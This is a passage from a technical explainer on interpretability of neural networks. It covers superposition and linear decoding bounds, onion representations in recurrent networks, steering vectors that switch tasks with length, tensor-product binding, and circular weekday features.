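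For non-linear decoding, Garg and colleagues use a classical result from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements. Many lists of feature values could have produced a given activation, and the decoder picks the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable representation vectors, this recovers every $k$-sparse list exactly, using a number of dimensions proportional to $k \log(m/k)$.

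For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that roughly $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough and at least about $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ are necessary, given feature values between −1 and 1 and a fixed error $\varepsilon$. The table uses a million features ($m$) with ten active at a time ($k$), and natural logarithms.

| Decoding | Number of dimensions | $k = 10$, $m = 1{,}000{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
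| Non-linear, enough | $k \log(m/k)$ | 115 |
| Linear, necessary | $(k^2/\log k)\log(m/k)$ | 500 |
| Linear, enough | $k^2 \log m$ | 1,382 |

The formulas show how the required number of dimensions grows. The values in the last column are not actual dimension counts, because all three formulas omit constant factors and the linear ones also omit the dependence on $\varepsilon$. Doubling the number of active features roughly doubles the dimensions needed for non-linear decoding and nearly quadruples those needed for linear decoding. With either kind of decoding, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, so superposition is compatible with linear decoding as long as few features are active at once.

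For features that are either 0 or 1, Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for probes whose readings only have to fall on the correct side of a threshold. So although the triangle was harmless for a probe that only sorts inputs into on and off, sorting doesn't lower the requirement in the worst case. Adding a constant and a ReLU to the probe doesn't change the growth either, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings and so can't separate inputs that no threshold separated before.

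For a network that has to compute with the readings, keeping the error small is still more useful than sorting correctly. Suppose that a probe gives anything up to 0.49 when its feature is off and between 0.51 and 1 when it is on. A neuron that adds two such readings may get 1.02 when both features are on and 1.49 when only one is, so the sum doesn't show whether both are on. If every reading is less than 1/4 from the true value, the sum is above 1.5 exactly when both are on. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result: for some pairs of features that a threshold can detect separately, even a further layer of neurons may not make "both are on" detectable by a threshold.

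Hänni and colleagues had already used the inequality that Garg and colleagues use for linear accessibility, but they called it "$\varepsilon$-linear representation". "Linear representation" therefore refers to reading in Hänni's paper and to storage in Garg's. In Anthropic's 2024 update, Chris Olah considered adding "almost linearly readable" to the definition of a linear representation but left the question open. He noted that readability follows from the other conditions when features are one-dimensional and well separated. The theorems show how well separated the features must be to guarantee readability for every combination of active features.

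### Why linear decoding needs about $k^2$ dimensions

To show that $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough, fill each representation vector with random entries of $+1/\sqrt d$ and $-1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, and use the same vector as the probe. Every vector has length 1, so each probe registers its own feature at full strength. The dot product of two different vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt d$ in size, and the probability that it exceeds some limit $\mu$ is at most $2e^{-d\mu^2/2}$. This falls so fast that a number of dimensions proportional to $(\log m)/\mu^2$ keeps all of the roughly $m^2/2$ pairs below the limit. With $k$ active features the interference is then less than $k\mu$, so we need $\mu = \varepsilon/k$, and substituting this gives

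$$d \;\propto\; \frac{k^2 \log m}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The square appears because doubling $k$ halves the overlap we can allow, and halving the overlaps takes four times as many dimensions.

The lower bound must hold for every choice of probes and representation vectors, including those in which the two differ. The proof puts all the dot products $b_i \cdot a_j$ into an $m \times m$ table. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each probe has to register its own feature. The table's rank, the largest number of rows of which none is a weighted sum of the others, is at most $d$, because all the vectors have only $d$ entries. Noga Alon proved that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. So if $d$ is too small, some entry off the diagonal must be larger than $\varepsilon/k$.

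One such entry causes little error, because it takes $k$ of them to shift a reading by $\varepsilon$. But Alon's theorem also applies to the smaller table for any selection of features, so every group of $m/(4k+1)$ features contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, from graph theory, then shows that there are enough such pairs for some probe to respond to at least $2k$ other features. At least $k$ of those responses have the same sign. If we switch on only $k$ features whose responses share a sign, the reading for the probe's own feature exceeds $\varepsilon$ in size, although that feature is off.

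The first proof also shows how much the constants matter. Its full bound guarantees success with $4k^2 \ln m / \varepsilon^2$ dimensions. For a million features with ten active, that is about 22,000 dimensions for an error of 0.5 and about 550,000 for an error of 0.1, compared with 1,382 from the bare formula. Better arrangements may need fewer dimensions.

This is a reason to be cautious about a comparison that Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) make in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They write that researchers "routinely" overlook the difference between representation and accessibility. As an example, they calculate that for a million features with 100 active, non-linear recovery needs about 920 dimensions and linear recovery about 20,000. They say a typical hidden size of 4,096 is enough for the first and far too small for the second. But these numbers come from setting every constant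 in the formulas to 1. In their own simulations, non-linear recovery began to work at about twice the number of dimensions the formula gives. If the unknown constant for linear recovery were 0.2, the lower bound would fall below 4,096 dimensions.

### Every combination, or almost every combination

The linear theorems require the probes to work for every set of $k$ active features, including the set chosen in the lower-bound proof to maximize interference. Most sets cause less interference. When the representation vectors are random, some active features raise a probe's reading and others lower it, so their effects partly cancel. The total interference is typically about $\sqrt{k/d}$, much less than the worst case of about $k/\sqrt d$.

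Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, turns this into a theorem. Choose the set of active features first and then draw the representation vectors at random. Without noise, every reading is within $\varepsilon$ of its true value with probability at least $1 - \delta$, provided that

$$d \ge \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}$$

The number of dimensions grows with $k$ instead of $k^2$. For a million features with ten active, an error of 0.5 and a 1 per cent chance of failure, it is about 1,500, compared with 22,000 for the guarantee that covers all combinations.

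The two results are compatible. There are more than $10^{53}$ ways to choose ten features out of a million, so probes can succeed on nearly all of them and still fail on a vast number. The weaker guarantee may be enough for average accuracy on ordinary text. A probe that has to work on unusual combinations (Vompa's example is "Christmas in July") needs something closer to the stronger guarantee, since a trained model's vectors aren't random and the combinations that fail may not be random either. Vompa says the connection between these bounds and how language models work "remains speculative".

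Barin-Pacela and colleagues used artificial data, where they knew the true features, to fit probes on some combinations of active features and test them on others. In simulations with up to 500 features, linear probes were right about 83 per cent of the time on the new combinations, and a non-linear sparse decoder that had learned its own vectors was right about 92 per cent of the time. Given the true vectors, the decoder was right about 97 per cent of the time. Interference may not explain the whole gap, because if two features always appear together in the training data, a probe may learn to rely on the wrong one. It would then fail on new combinations even if the space had enough dimensions to avoid interference.

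On activations from Gemma-2-2B, the differences nearly disappeared, with the sparse decoder averaging 95.8 per cent across eight text-classification tasks and linear probes 95.6. But these tasks didn't hold out any combinations of concepts, because no public benchmark for natural text does, so they don't show whether linear probes fail on real models as they did in the artificial setting.

### Vectors, probes and the angles between them

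In the random construction, each feature's probe is its own representation vector, and different features' vectors are nearly orthogonal. Linear accessibility doesn't require this in general. The interference formula only requires $b_i \cdot a_j$ to be small, so a feature's vector must be nearly orthogonal to the other features' probes but can overlap heavily with their vectors.

Here is an example in four dimensions, based on a construction by Garg and colleagues:

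$$a_1 = (1,0,3,0), \quad a_2 = (0,1,3,0), \qquad b_1 = (1,0,0,3), \quad b_2 = (0,1,0,3)$$

Each probe has a dot product of 1 with its own feature's vector and 0 with the other's, so both features are perfectly readable. Yet the two representation vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.9, as do the two probes, while each feature's vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.1 with its own probe. Garg and colleagues prove that exponentially many features can have this kind of geometry and still fit in about $k^2 \log m$ dimensions.

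The probes aren't unique, either. The vectors $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$ read the same two features exactly. So do $(10,-9,3,0)/19$ and $(-9,10,3,0)/19$, which are the shortest probes that work. The cosine between the two probes is 0.9 for the earlier pair, 0 for the second and −0.9 for the third. All three pairs give identical readings on every activation in the example and differ only on activations that never occur. A cosine between two fitted probes can therefore reflect the fitting method as much as the model. The previous section gave a similar warning based on changing the axes of the space, but here the axes stay fixed.

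Such arrangements do need long vectors, because a vector and its probe must have a dot product of about 1. If the cosine between them is 0.1, their lengths must multiply to about 10. Garg and colleagues show that if neither may be longer than 1, then as the error shrinks to zero, each feature's vector and probe coincide and different features are at right angles, as in the familiar picture.

The distinction also applies to sparse autoencoders, which have two vectors for each feature. The encoder computes the feature's strength from the dot product of the activation with one vector, and the decoder multiplies that strength by the other vector and adds the result to the reconstruction. The two vectors often differ after training, and researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's "true" direction. On Garg and colleagues' account, the encoder vector is a probe and the decoder vector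 is a representation vector, so a feature can have both. They serve different purposes, like the measuring and steering directions of the previous section. The cosine between two decoder vectors measures how similar the features' contributions to the activation are. We can check whether one feature disturbs the reading of another by taking the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector with the second feature's encoder vector.

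The encoder is also subject to the limits of linear reading, because it takes all its dot products in one step and then only removes the small or negative ones. Vompa suggests that a language model, which has many layers, may be able to use features packed too densely for such an encoder to find. In a test on one layer of Qwen3-4B, Vompa replaced the activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The prediction loss rose by 0.100 with a one-step encoder, and by 0.041 with an encoder that found features one after another, subtracting each before looking for the next. This result is consistent with the suggestion but doesn't prove it, because each autoencoder learned its own list of vectors and the second may have learned a better one. Vompa also tested its own alternative, which refines all the strengths together. With 4 rounds of refinement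 it did about as well as the one-step encoder (0.098), and with 16 it did worse (0.132).

### What the theorems assume about a model

The lower bound holds for any arrangement of vectors, including one produced by training, but only if the activation is exactly a sum over some list of features. Applying it to a language model requires knowing how many features there are, how many are active at once and how much error the later layers tolerate, and nobody has established these numbers. The upper bounds show that good arrangements exist, but not that training finds them.

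Using few dimensions doesn't show that a model stores features as a sum, because other schemes can use even fewer. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) considers a layer that must compute, for every pair of features, whether both are on. If the layer may store features in some way other than a sum, $2k$ dimensions are enough, however many features there are, and a single neuron with a threshold can read each pair. Vompa describes a cruder scheme, in which the activation lists the index numbers and values of the active features. This also takes a number of dimensions proportional to $k$, but a slight error in an index number would turn one feature into an unrelated one. Small errors do less damage to a sum, which is one reason to expect sums in networks that learn by small adjustments.

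Readability is also different from use. Even if a layer makes an exponential number of features readable, the next layer has a limited number of neurons, and each computes only one dot product. Later layers must therefore be doing more than reading out features one by one, as Garg and colleagues observe.

They leave open when features can be linearly accessible without being linearly represented. Simple cases are easy to construct. Suppose that two features have values $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the activation is

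$$f = (z_1,\; z_2,\; z_1z_2)$$

The probes $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0)$ read both features without error. But the activation isn't a sum of one fixed vector per feature, because switching on the second feature adds $(0,1,0)$ when the first is off and $(0,1,1)$ when it is on. So linear probes can read two features perfectly even when the activation isn't a sum of those features, although here it would be a sum if "both are on" counted as a third feature.

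## Whether features add and scale

Chris Olah revised the definition of a linear representation in Anthropic's July 2024 update. He thought the 2022 definition had conflated the claim that every feature is one-dimensional (a single direction with a strength) with the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. Research on the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, had put the first claim in doubt, and Olah kept the second. His revised definition rules out activations like $(z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$, where what one feature adds depends on the other.

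The surviving claim has two parts, and Hewitt (2026) quotes and then criticizes both in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. "Composition as Addition" means that a model represents the presence of a feature by adding that feature's vector, so informal feedback gets the vector for feedback plus the vector for informal writing. "Intensity as Scaling" means that the vector's length represents the feature's intensity, so a text that may or may not be about Monday gets a shorter Monday vector than one that plainly is.

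To put this in symbols, let $g_i(t)$ be what feature $i$ contributes to the activation at strength $t$. The two properties are

$$f = g_1(t_1) + g_2(t_2) + \dots \qquad\text{and}\qquad g_i(t) = t\,W_i$$

Adding and scaling can each hold without the other. A feature that contributes $(t, t^2)$ at strength $t$ can add to other features, but it doesn't scale, because its direction changes from $(1, 1)$ at strength 1 to $(1, 2)$ at strength 2. In $(z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$, each feature scales while the other is off, but the two don't add, because the third coordinate is nonzero only when both are on.

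Olah's wording lets "intensity" cover both how strong a feature is and how confident the model is that it's present. A mildly annoyed letter and a letter that could be either furious or a joke might therefore both get an anger vector of half the usual length. Olah also allows that a feature that is only ever on or off may not have to scale.

### What depends on the two properties

Olah thought that most interpretability work could adapt with little change if some features turned out to have several dimensions. But if features didn't add and scale, he thought it would be "back to the drawing board", and researchers would need to reopen questions such as how to think about a network's weights.

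The reason is that a neuron's dot product with its weights $w$ then splits into one term per feature:

$$w \cdot f = t_1\,(w \cdot W_1) + t_2\,(w \cdot W_2) + \dots$$

The number $w \cdot W_1$ describes how the first feature affects this neuron's input, whatever else is in the text, so researchers can study the connection between a feature and a neuron on its own. If the neuron instead has weights (0, 1, −2) and the activation is $(z_1, z_2, z_1z_2)$, switching on the second feature raises the neuron's input by 1 when the first feature is off and lowers it by 1 when the first is on. No single number then describes the connection between the second feature and the neuron. With two features, we can solve this by treating "both are on" as a third feature, but a network with a million features has about 500 billion pairs, and it might need triples too.

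Olah did not decide whether to add near-linear readability as a third property, though he suspected that multidimensional features might need it. This property is close to what Garg and colleagues call linear accessibility.

### Positions stored as lengths

If a feature vector's length represents the feature's intensity, a network can't also use length to represent something else. But in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found small networks that use length to record the order of items in a list.

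The networks were gated recurrent units, or GRUs, an older design that reads one token at a time and stores its memory in a single vector, its state. Each network read up to nine tokens drawn at random from a set of 30. It then had to repeat them in order from the state alone, with each output fed back as the next input.

A toy model that Csordás and colleagues built shows the scheme. It stores the first token's vector at length 1, the second at 0.4, the third at 0.16, and so on, each time multiplying by 0.4. With two tokens, $a = (1, 0)$ and $b = (0, 1)$, the sequence $b, a, a$ becomes

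$$(0, 1) + 0.4\,(1, 0) + 0.16\,(1, 0) = (0.56,\; 1)$$

The entry for $b$ is larger, so the model outputs $b$ and subtracts (0, 1). This leaves (0.56, 0), so it outputs $a$ and subtracts (0.4, 0). That leaves (0.16, 0), and it outputs $a$ again. The sequence $a, b, a$ would have given (1.16, 0.4). The factor has to be below 0.5 so that all the later tokens together weigh less than the current one, which keeps the current token's entry the largest. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the model peels off one layer at a time.

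No linear probe can read the second token from this state. For the eight possible sequences of three tokens, the two entries always sum to 1.56, so the first entry holds all the information. Its possible values are 0, 0.16, 0.4, 0.56, 1, 1.16, 1.4 and 1.56. The second token is $b$ for the first two values, $a$ for the next two, $b$ for the two after that and $a$ for the last two, so no single threshold separates the $a$s from the $b$s.

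To find out what trained networks do, Csordás and colleagues tried to edit the networks' states. In one method, they assumed that each position has its own subspace, a set of directions that no other position uses. They looked for a rotation of the state that would give each position its own entries, then replaced some positions' entries with those from another sequence's state. If the assumption was right, the network would output a mixture of the two sequences. In another method, they assumed subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. In the onion method, they replaced a token by adding the difference between the new token's vector and the old one's, multiplied by a scale that depended on the position. The table gives the percentage of edits that worked, averaged over five training runs.

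| Size of the state | Task accuracy | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 83 |
| 64 | 97 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 100 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 100 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 512 | 100 | 91 | 100 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

The onion edits also worked on the largest networks, which clearly have separate subspaces, so their success alone doesn't show that a network uses an onion representation. Csordás and colleagues suspect that fitting a separate decay rate for each entry of the state made their method flexible enough to imitate subspaces. The case for an onion representation in the two smallest networks therefore depends on the failure of the linear edits and on two further observations.

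The first is how tokens enter the state. A GRU's gates set how much of each new token enters each entry of the state. In the network of size 1,024, groups of gates closed abruptly at different positions, which reserved some entries for each token. In the network of size 64, all the gates closed gradually and together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the last.

The other comes from probes. On the networks of size 64, a linear probe scored 1 per cent and a small nonlinear network scored 4 per cent, while a probe that peeled off one token at a time scored 97 per cent. So the obstacle was reading everything in one step, and a more powerful one-step probe wouldn't have helped much. Csordás and colleagues then trained networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs while repeating the list, and so couldn't peel. The linear probe scored 89 per cent on these. The onion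 is appealing partly because it needs only 30 directions. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than 64 dimensions can hold at right angles. But the networks without feedback also managed with 64 dimensions. How a network will read its memory seems to matter as much as the memory's size.

Calling the onion nonlinear needs some care, because the toy state is literally a sum. Suppose we take the features to be "$a$ is first", "$a$ is second" and so on. Then each feature adds a fixed vector whatever the others do, which satisfies addition and also the storage claim as Garg and colleagues define it. What fails is scaling. The vectors for "$a$ is first" and "$a$ is second" are parallel, so the first feature at strength 0.4 would be indistinguishable from the second at full strength. The 2022 definition's picture of one direction per feature fails as well. (In the trained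 networks the vectors are only roughly parallel, because different entries decay at different rates.)

An onion also has a drawback, because the network can only access its contents in order. Csordás and colleagues think similar schemes could arise in transformers but didn't test any. Lee and colleagues count the result against the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as directions. The result doesn't contradict the weak form, that networks represent some features this way.

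### One vector, four tasks

John Hewitt admired the onion result but wanted a counterexample closer to large language models and to how people steer them. In November 2026, Hewitt published two experiments that use common language models and ordinary steering goals.

In the first, a single vector $v$ can steer the model to do any of four tasks, depending only on the vector's length. Adding $\alpha_1v$ to the activation makes the model do only the first task, adding $\alpha_2v$ only the second, and so on. One of the tasks is to write in a negative tone. The model gets a request, such as to write a few sentences about a weekly trip to the corner shop, and another language model judges the sentiment of the reply. Lengthening the vector switches the model to another task, whereas it would make the reply more negative if length meant intensity.

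In the second experiment, adding a vector that steers for one task to a vector that steers for another gives a vector that steers for a third task, unrelated to both.

Hewitt found these vectors by gradient descent, the method used to train the networks. It gradually adjusts a vector's entries to make examples of the desired behaviour more probable, with a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence to limit how far the network's predictions shift.

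Some switching of this kind can happen even where everything before the final softmax is linear. Take a model with five words, numbered 0 to 4, and a vector $v$ such that adding $c\,v$ to the final activation gives word $k$ the score

$$10\,k\,c - 5k^2$$

Each score is a straight-line function of $c$, as it must be at the last layer. Yet a different word wins at each length:

| Length $c$ | Scores of words 0 to 4 | Most likely word | Its probability |
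|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, −5, −20, −45, −80 | 0 | 0.993 |
| 1 | 0, 5, 0, −15, −40 | 1 | 0.987 |
| 2 | 0, 15, 20, 15, 0 | 2 | 0.987 |
| 3 | 0, 25, 40, 45, 40 | 3 | 0.987 |
| 4 | 0, 35, 60, 75, 80 | 4 | 0.993 |

The top token changed in a similar way when Park, Choe and Veitch lengthened their gender vector in LLaMA-2. If the five words were "cold", "cool", "mild", "warm" and "hot", we would call $v$ a temperature direction and cite it as a good example of scaling.

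Sums can behave the same way. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the amounts of two vectors that we add, and give "person" a score of 0, "woman" $10r_1 - 5$, "monarch" $10r_2 - 5$ and "queen" $10r_1 + 10r_2 - 10$. One unit of the first vector makes "woman" the most likely word, one unit of the second makes "monarch" the most likely, and one unit of each makes "queen" the most likely, each time with a probability of about 0.987. The sum produces a new word because the two vectors' effects on the scores add as they should.

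Hewitt's experiments matter because the tasks are unrelated. A direction that runs from cold to hot has a single meaning that comes in degrees, which a direction through four unrelated tasks lacks. A network's arithmetic doesn't require the behaviours along a line to have anything in common, and Hewitt found lines in real models where they don't.

In practice, someone who has tested a steering vector at one length can't assume that a longer version does more of the same. They also have to test the sum of two vectors, even if they have already tested each one separately. Hewitt cites other work that had trouble steering for several concepts at once but also found ways to do it better.

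### Are optimised vectors natural?

One objection is that these vectors aren't the model's features. An activation has thousands of entries, so a search over steering vectors can adjust thousands of numbers to produce only a few behaviours. It may find a line through activation space that happens to pass through four useful regions, even though no text would ever move the model's activation along that line. In 2024, a researcher writing on the forum LessWrong as jacob g w reported that several steering vectors, all at right angles to one another, can trigger very similar behaviour. At most a few of these can be directions the model itself uses for that behaviour, if it uses any.

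Hewitt expected this objection and rejects it. Hewitt sees no reason to call the usual alternatives, difference-in-means vectors and vectors from sparse autoencoders, more natural than vectors found by gradient descent, which steer better while keeping the quality of the text. Hewitt argues that averages in high-dimensional spaces are "odd, unnatural objects" too, and that anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt agrees that this may be possible and that some directions may be truly linear, and objects only to relying on linearity as a general rule.

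The point about averages seems right, since the average of many activations can lie where no activation does. The point about performance is weaker. A vector that steers well is useful, but how well it steers gives no reason to think that the model encodes anything along it.

Naturalness already has a partial definition: a vector must describe a change in activations that the model's own inputs produce. This requirement makes sense at any layer. The steering directions of Park, Choe and Veitch meet it because they are differences between activations on real contexts. An optimised vector may not meet it, and nobody has shown that Hewitt's vectors do.

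This dispute involves two functions, one that turns a text into an activation and one that turns an activation into an output. Olah's two properties, as written, concern the first function, because they describe how a model represents that a feature is present. Hewitt's experiments test the second, on activations that the researcher has altered.

Suppose that on every real text, the five-word model's activation extends between 0 and 1 along $v$. Then only word 0 or word 1 ever ranks highest, and the model encodes a single feature, the evidence for word 1 over word 0, whose intensity scales perfectly. A researcher who adds $3v$ will still get word 3. The claim that this feature scales is true for every value the model encodes, but the researcher can't use it to predict what happens outside the range from 0 to 1.

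Steering can easily leave the range. The model rescales activations before each layer, so adding a long vector shrinks the original content. If the added vector is ten times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, rescaling the sum to the activation's original length leaves the original content at about a tenth of its former size.

This distinction also weakens much of the evidence for linearity. Olah treats successful steering, along with successful probing, as support for the claim that representations are mathematically linear. But if we can learn nothing about how the model encodes its inputs from an optimised vector that doesn't add or scale as expected, we can learn little from one that does. Critics who dismiss Hewitt's vectors for this reason therefore can't cite the success of similar vectors as evidence for linearity.

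To test encoding, we could collect real texts that call for each of Hewitt's four tasks and compute a difference-in-means vector for each task from the model's activations. If the model itself distinguished the tasks by vector length, the four vectors would be parallel but differ in length, like those for the same token at different positions in an onion representation. If they pointed in different directions, the single vector's four uses would reflect how later layers respond to unusual activations.

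*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) comes close to such a test for addition. Zhang and McCoy took sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" and replaced one subject with another. In ModernBERT, a model that turns whole sentences into vectors, the same replacement in different sentences moved the vector in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.89. That is very close to parallel for a space with hundreds of dimensions, although exact addition would give 1.

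### Dog bites man

Exact addition would bring a problem of its own. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same three concepts, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms:

$$\text{dog} + \text{bites} + \text{man} = \text{man} + \text{bites} + \text{dog}$$

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make the same point in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, using the example of a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck. In 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn had already used this difficulty to argue that neural networks are inherently bad at representing relations.

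One solution is to count "dog as biter" and "dog as bitten" as separate features, each with its own vector, so that the two sentences get different sums. But every noun then needs a vector for every part it can play in a sentence, and the two dog vectors may have nothing in common. Zhang and McCoy think the number of features would be hopelessly large for natural language.

Paul Smolensky's tensor product representation, from 1990, constructs the vector for each pair from two parts. Each concept (the filler) has a vector $f$, and each part it can play (the role) has a vector $r$. Binding them means multiplying every entry of $f$ by every entry of $r$, which gives a table of numbers, $f r^\top$. The representation of a sentence is the sum of these tables:

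$$f_1r_1^\top + f_2r_2^\top + \dots$$

For a small example, let dog be (1, 0), man (0, 1), the role of biter (1, 0) and the role of bitten (1, 1). Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, we get

$$\text{dog bites man} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{man bites dog} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

To find who did the biting, multiply the table by a vector $u$ that has a dot product of 1 with the biter role and 0 with the other. Here $u$ is (1, −1). The first table gives (1, 0), the vector for dog, and the second gives (0, 1), the vector for man. Multiplying by (0, 1) instead gives the one who was bitten. Vectors like these exist whenever the role vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

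The number of entries in each table is the filler's length times the role's length. A network contains no such table, so Zhang and McCoy assume that an activation is a linear function of the table. They then fit the fillers, the roles and the linear function to a network's activations.

They first did this for recurrent networks that had learned to copy or reverse sequences of six symbols. When they replaced a network's state with the fitted approximation, the network still gave the right output 99.97 per cent of the time. They also tried a version of the word-analogy test on the states. For example, the state for 2, 1, 7 minus the state for 3, 1, 0 plus the state for 3, 5, 0 should give the state for 2, 5, 7. The nearest state was the right one in 99.2 per cent of cases. Unlike the usual test of word embeddings, this one allowed the three input sequences as answers.

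They then tested the approximation on the sentences about actors and chefs, which combined 77 occupations with five verbs. For the language models Qwen3-8B, OLMo2-13B and GPT-OSS-20B, it explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the activation at the full stop. For three embedding models, it explained more than 90 per cent. The rest of the variance in the language models may come from other information at the full stop, or from interactions between the words that no sum over pairs can capture.

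Another experiment tested whether models use this structure. Given "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", a language model should continue with "actor". Replacing an activation at the right layer and token with the one from the same prompt about a linguist makes the model answer "linguist". Zhang and McCoy computed this change from their fitted fillers and roles, without using a second activation from the model. Across layers and positions, the effects of the computed changes had a correlation of at least 0.9998 with the effects of real replacements in all three language models. Unlike Hewitt's vectors, the computed changes imitate a change that a real text would make.

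The result is better evidence for addition than for binding. In this experiment the filler vectors had 128 entries and the role vectors had four, while the sentences contain only 82 different fillers and three roles. Because the vectors have more entries than there are fillers or roles, all the filler vectors can be linearly independent, and so can all the role vectors. The fitted linear function can then give "actor as subject" and "actor as object" any two vectors, so the formula would fit just as well if the model had learned an unrelated vector for every pair. If the model binds fillers to roles instead, the vectors for familiar pairs should predict the vector for a new pair. Zhang and McCoy tested this by training on some pairs and testing on others. They report that the approximation carried over to the new pairs, though they describe the experiment as exploratory.

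### Is a bound representation linear?

For a fixed role, the contribution of a filler is a linear function of the filler's vector, so we can write it as a matrix times that vector. The representation of a sentence becomes

$$A\,f_{\text{biter}} + B\,f_{\text{bitten}}$$

with one matrix for each role. Wattenberg and Viégas discuss this form under the name additive matrix binding and point out its likeness to attention, the part of a transformer that copies information between tokens. An attention layer multiplies what it copies by a matrix before adding it to the receiving token's residual stream. If one such layer copied information from the previous token, the stream would hold the current token's features as $f$ and the previous token's features as $Af$.

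Whether this counts as linear depends on the choice of features. If the features are pairs such as "dog as biter", each pair has a fixed vector, $A$ times the vector for dog. These vectors add, and each can scale with the feature's intensity, so Olah's two properties hold. If the features are "dog" and "biter" separately, addition fails. A dog in the sentence adds one vector if it bites and a different one if it is bitten, and no vector represents "biter" on its own. Because the representation multiplies filler and role, it is linear in either one only when the other is fixed.

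Wattenberg and Viégas show that if a network combines two lists of active concepts, $x$ and $y$, in the form $x + Ay$, a sparse autoencoder would probably learn $2m$ vectors for $m$ concepts. Each concept would appear twice, as $v$ and as $Av$, and the autoencoder's list of vectors would not show that the two are related. They call these echo features. If a network instead bound concepts by multiplication, $m$ concepts could give $m^2$ vectors, or 100 million for 10,000 concepts, and many combinations would be too rare for the autoencoder to find. They mention a small language model in which an autoencoder found no general feature for English prepositions but found separate features for prepositions in scientific writing and in discussions of poetry. Binding would produce this pattern, but it could have other causes.

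Echo features would also complicate steering. In a hypothetical example from Wattenberg and Viégas, the residual stream contains a toxicity vector for the current token and an echo of that vector for the previous token. A probe could perform well by using either or both, while later layers might weight the two quite differently when predicting the next word.

As of 2024, evidence was mixed on whether large networks bind concepts with tensor products. Recurrent networks showed signs of them, while a study of CLIP, a model that matches images to captions, mostly found none. A transformer can also avoid the problem because it keeps a separate activation for each token instead of squeezing a whole sentence into one vector. Some models appear to link tokens by giving them matching identifiers, much as a database does. These identifiers might differ on every occasion and mean nothing except that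 they match, in which case a probe or an autoencoder would have no stable direction to find.

The onion fits the filler-role formula too. Its roles are the positions, and each role vector is a single number, 1 for the first position, 0.4 for the second and 0.16 for the third. Single numbers can't be linearly independent, so no vector $u$ can pick out one position and cancel the rest, which is why linear probes fail. If the role vectors have enough dimensions, the same formula gives a memory in which a linear probe can read every position. Each position then has its own slot, which needs about as many dimensions as the fillers span because it can hold any of them. Zhang and McCoy call such representations "multi-dimensionally linear". Olah's revision permits them, but the 2022 definition does not.

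## Whether a linear feature may have several dimensions

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues reported the circles of weekdays that prompted Olah's revision. They at first presented these circles as features that are not linear. Whether that was right depends on which of the definitions covered so far is used.

### Seven days on a circle

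Suppose a model spaces the seven days evenly around a circle of radius 1. Counting Monday as day 0, day $k$ has the activation

$$v_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Monday's vector has a dot product of 1 with itself, 0.62 with Tuesday's and Sunday's, −0.22 with Wednesday's and Saturday's, and −0.90 with Thursday's and Friday's. A probe along Monday's vector with a threshold of 0.8 therefore picks out Monday, and the same method works for every other day.

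But no single direction puts the whole week in order, because the readings along any direction rise on one side of the circle and fall on the other. At most five consecutive days can be in order. Along one direction, for example, the readings for Monday to Friday are −0.97, −0.78, 0, 0.78 and 0.97, but Saturday's is 0.43 and Sunday's is −0.43.

Linear accessibility requires that a value be recoverable within a stated error, so whether a feature qualifies depends on which value we want to recover. The table gives the lowest worst-case error that a linear probe with a constant term can achieve.

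| Value the probe should give | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|
| Either coordinate of the circle | 0 |
| 1 for Monday, 0 for any other day | 0.40 |
| The day's number, from 1 to 7 | 1.57 |

A linear probe can recover the position on the circle exactly, but not the day's number. "Is it Monday?" is a borderline case because a threshold on the probe's reading sorts the days correctly, but the reading is a poor estimate of 1 for yes or 0 for no. The threshold also assumes that every day has the same strength. Tuesday at double strength gives a reading of 1.25 on Monday's probe, so the threshold would classify it as Monday. Using seven probes, one along each day's vector, and choosing the day with the highest reading works at any strength.

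Under the 2022 definition, which gives each feature one direction, "the day of the week" can't be a single feature. The same seven activations fit the definition if we count the two coordinates as two features, or if we count each day as its own feature, with exactly one on at a time. Either way, each activation is exactly a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. So the circle is a counterexample only if there is some reason to count the day of the week as one feature.

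### Features that do not come apart

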